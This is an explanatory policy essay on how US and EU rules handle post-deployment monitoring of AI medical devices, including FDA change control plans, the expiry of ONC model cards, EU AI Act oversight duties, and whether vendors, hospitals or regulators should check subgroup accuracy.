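The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through a pathway for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This requires little evidence about patients. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, summarises a review of 1,357 authorised devices. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. (Trials that nobody registered would not appear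 in this count.)

Once a device is in use, its manufacturer must report adverse events and maintain a quality system, and must usually seek a new authorisation before making a significant change. The FDA can attach further conditions to particular types of device, but manufacturers have no general duty to publish accuracy by subgroup every year.

The requirement for a new authorisation does not suit software that needs regular updates. Since 2022, the law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned.

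Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain a pneumonia detector each year, as long as its sensitivity on a fixed set of X-rays stays above 85%. The manufacturer can then repair a decline in accuracy quickly. But if the plan tests only overall sensitivity, a retrained version that misses more cases in a small subgroup can still pass, and no regulator will review it before release. Whether that subgroup is protected depends on whether the plan includes a test for it.

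The FDA has set out broader expectations in separate draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, these include validation across representative populations and monitoring for drift after release. However, the FDA's agenda still lists the guidance among documents to finalise, and even final guidance does not bind manufacturers.

Monitoring may become more important for generative AI, which includes language models. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate these devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.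 That could bring useful systems to patients sooner, but patients in a small subgroup could be worse off if monitoring took years to detect a decline in accuracy, as it can at a single hospital.

### A duty on hospitals, and less information from vendors

A separate federal law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they are medical devices. The term covers even paper flowcharts for triage (Crowell, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use one of the protected characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

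In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the provision on decision support among those parts, so it remains in force. The American College of Radiology considers it unclear how vigorously the government will enforce the provision, because HHS has reorganised and removed several compliance resources from its website.

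The duty to identify tools also has a gap. The algorithm that used health care costs as a measure of need disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The general ban on discrimination would cover it, but a hospital that searched only for tools that use race as an input would not find it.

Until now, hospitals could get some of the information for such a search from their health record vendors. A federal rule required vendors of certified health records to provide a "model card" for the predictive tools they supplied. The card covered the inputs, the training data and how the developer tested and monitored validity and fairness, although vendors could mark some items as unavailable. No other federal rule came as close to requiring information about fairness over time.

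That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October. ONC dropped many of its proposed cuts but kept this one. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes the model card contents and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule also ends the requirement to submit plans for real-world testing.

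Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC based the proposed change on the government's deregulation policy and a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The second reason has some merit, because a nurse with a few seconds for an alert will not read a model card, and a card written before a tool's accuracy declined would not warn her of the decline. But the people who choose and check a hospital's software are the most likely to need the card. They still have a legal duty to find out which tools use sex or race, although the certification rules no longer require the vendor to tell them. They can demand the information in a contract, which is probably easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital.

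### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs outside certification. For such systems it sets three duties that bear on monitoring and review:

- Manufacturers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers have to be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.
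- Hospitals, as "deployers", must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system as its instructions describe. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the manufacturer.
- Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

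The Act also requires the instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Because a system must keep meeting requirements for accuracy and control of bias, a regulator could reasonably ask for subgroup results after deployment, although the Act does not say so explicitly. The Act requires that overseers have authority and support, which goes beyond requiring a signature, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

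None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the dates moved because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

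The duties may change again before they apply. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a pending Commission proposal to make the EU's device regulations the primary framework for these products. Those regulations already require post-market surveillance by manufacturers, but they were not written to address declining accuracy in patient subgroups.

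One change in the Omnibus could help with subgroup checks. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which is needed to compare accuracy between ethnic groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias.

| Rule | Subgroup results after deployment | Evidence that human review works |
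|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Not required | Not required; a professional must be able to review the basis |
| FDA rules for authorised devices | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| US anti-discrimination rule | Not required; providers must make reasonable efforts to reduce risk | Not required |
| US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | Description of fairness monitoring; some items could be marked unavailable | Not required |
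| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for medical devices | Not explicitly required | Not required; overseers need competence, authority and support |

### How many hospitals check?

Many hospitals do more than the law requires. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

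The shares may well be higher by now, but they can include hospitals that did little testing. A hospital that compared men and women once, before it started using a model, could truthfully report an evaluation for bias. The share that tests several subgroups every quarter must be smaller. The figures also do not cover whether clinicians correct wrong outputs.

Local evaluation was more common at hospitals that belonged to a larger system, had high operating margins or built their own models, as expected given that evaluation takes statisticians and clean data. A hospital that buys a model because it cannot afford to build one is therefore less likely to find out whether the model works for its patients. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI, so fewer of their patients are exposed to this risk or benefit from a good system.

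Accreditation could make monitoring more common. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI. It recommends that hospitals assess bias, monitor quality after deployment and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation. If the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, most hospitals would have to comply, including those with no staff to do the monitoring.

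### What incident reports can capture

The FDA's system for reporting adverse events depends on someone recognising that a device may have contributed to harm. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. A malfunction is a failure of a device to meet its specifications or perform as intended. This definition suits a broken pump better than a decision support system with a sensitivity of 80%. Such a system is expected to miss one case in five, so no single missed case is a malfunction, and a fault can be detected only from the rate of missed cases.

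Reports would reveal little about the cases the system misses at the hospital with the new admission form. Suppose that half of the patients it misses are seriously harmed, that staff ask in one in five of those cases whether there should have been an alert, and that they report half of the cases in which they ask. If these guesses are right, one missed case in twenty leads to a report.

| | Missed cases a year | Reports a year |
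|---|---|---|
| Patients who need an interpreter, before | 13 | 0.6 |
| Patients who need an interpreter, after | 22 | 1.1 |
| All other patients | 147 | 7.4 |

The hospital would file eight or nine reports a year either way. One might concern a patient who needed an interpreter, but a single report would not be enough to show a decline. Combining reports from many hospitals could reveal one, but only if each report included the patient's language and someone knew how many such patients the system had assessed.

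Reports are better at revealing strange or dramatic errors than plausible ones. One report of an invented drug allergy may be enough for a vendor to find the cause and correct it everywhere. ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, has extended its reporting network for device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Such a network can also collect warnings about software that device law doesn't cover, but it will still miss errors that looked right to everyone who saw them.

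### Who should do the work?

The argument for giving vendors the main responsibility is that they can pool results from many hospitals. If fifty hospitals like the one above shared their results, the vendor would have 800 cases a quarter among patients who need an interpreter, compared with 16 at a single hospital. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65% at every hospital would add about 120 missed cases, far more than chance could explain. The vendor also knows when it changed the model, and only the vendor can retrain it.

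But if the cause is an admission form at one hospital, the vendor's pooled sensitivity falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The vendor also has a commercial reason not to look closely, and it learns patients' outcomes only if hospitals report them.

Hospitals have those outcomes, know when they changed a form or a laboratory test, and can compare what a clinician thought before and after seeing an output. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, argues that requiring reviewers to glance at an X-ray does not show how often they catch serious errors, so hospitals have to specify what reviewers should check and audit whether the check works. He also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene, which Health Data Management says includes overriding an output immediately, suspending a system across a unit and deciding when it is safe to use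 again.

The objection to having each hospital do its own monitoring is cost. Thousands of hospitals would repeat much the same analysis of the same products. Most would have too few cases to find anything, and the hospitals with the least money would do it worst. Schabacker himself wants suppliers to disclose their data in something like a nutrition label. ONC had abolished something similar three weeks before he spoke.

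A regulator could require vendors to measure the same things in the same way, and it could then combine and publish the results without a commercial interest in them. There is disagreement about whether the FDA has the power to do this. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress has since ordered the FDA to assess its powers over monitoring after deployment. Others think its existing powers are adequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

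Giving the FDA more power over devices would not let it regulate software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device. The FDA also does not run hospitals, so it cannot see whether a physician read a draft before signing it. For now, it is gathering methods for evaluating AI devices. In 2025 it asked the public how to measure their performance in real use, and it has given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating them in hospitals. Schabacker announced the contract in November 2026 and was still looking for hospitals to take part.

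These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each party is suited to a different part of the work. Vendors are best placed to measure accuracy in small subgroups across many sites, provided that hospitals send them outcomes. Only hospitals can detect a local fault or test whether their own clinicians correct errors. A regulator can require both to monitor and can set the minimum standard. This division fails if any party assumes that another is checking, and current American rules make that easy because a vendor can cite the clinician's review of each output as the safeguard while the hospital cites the vendor's validation.
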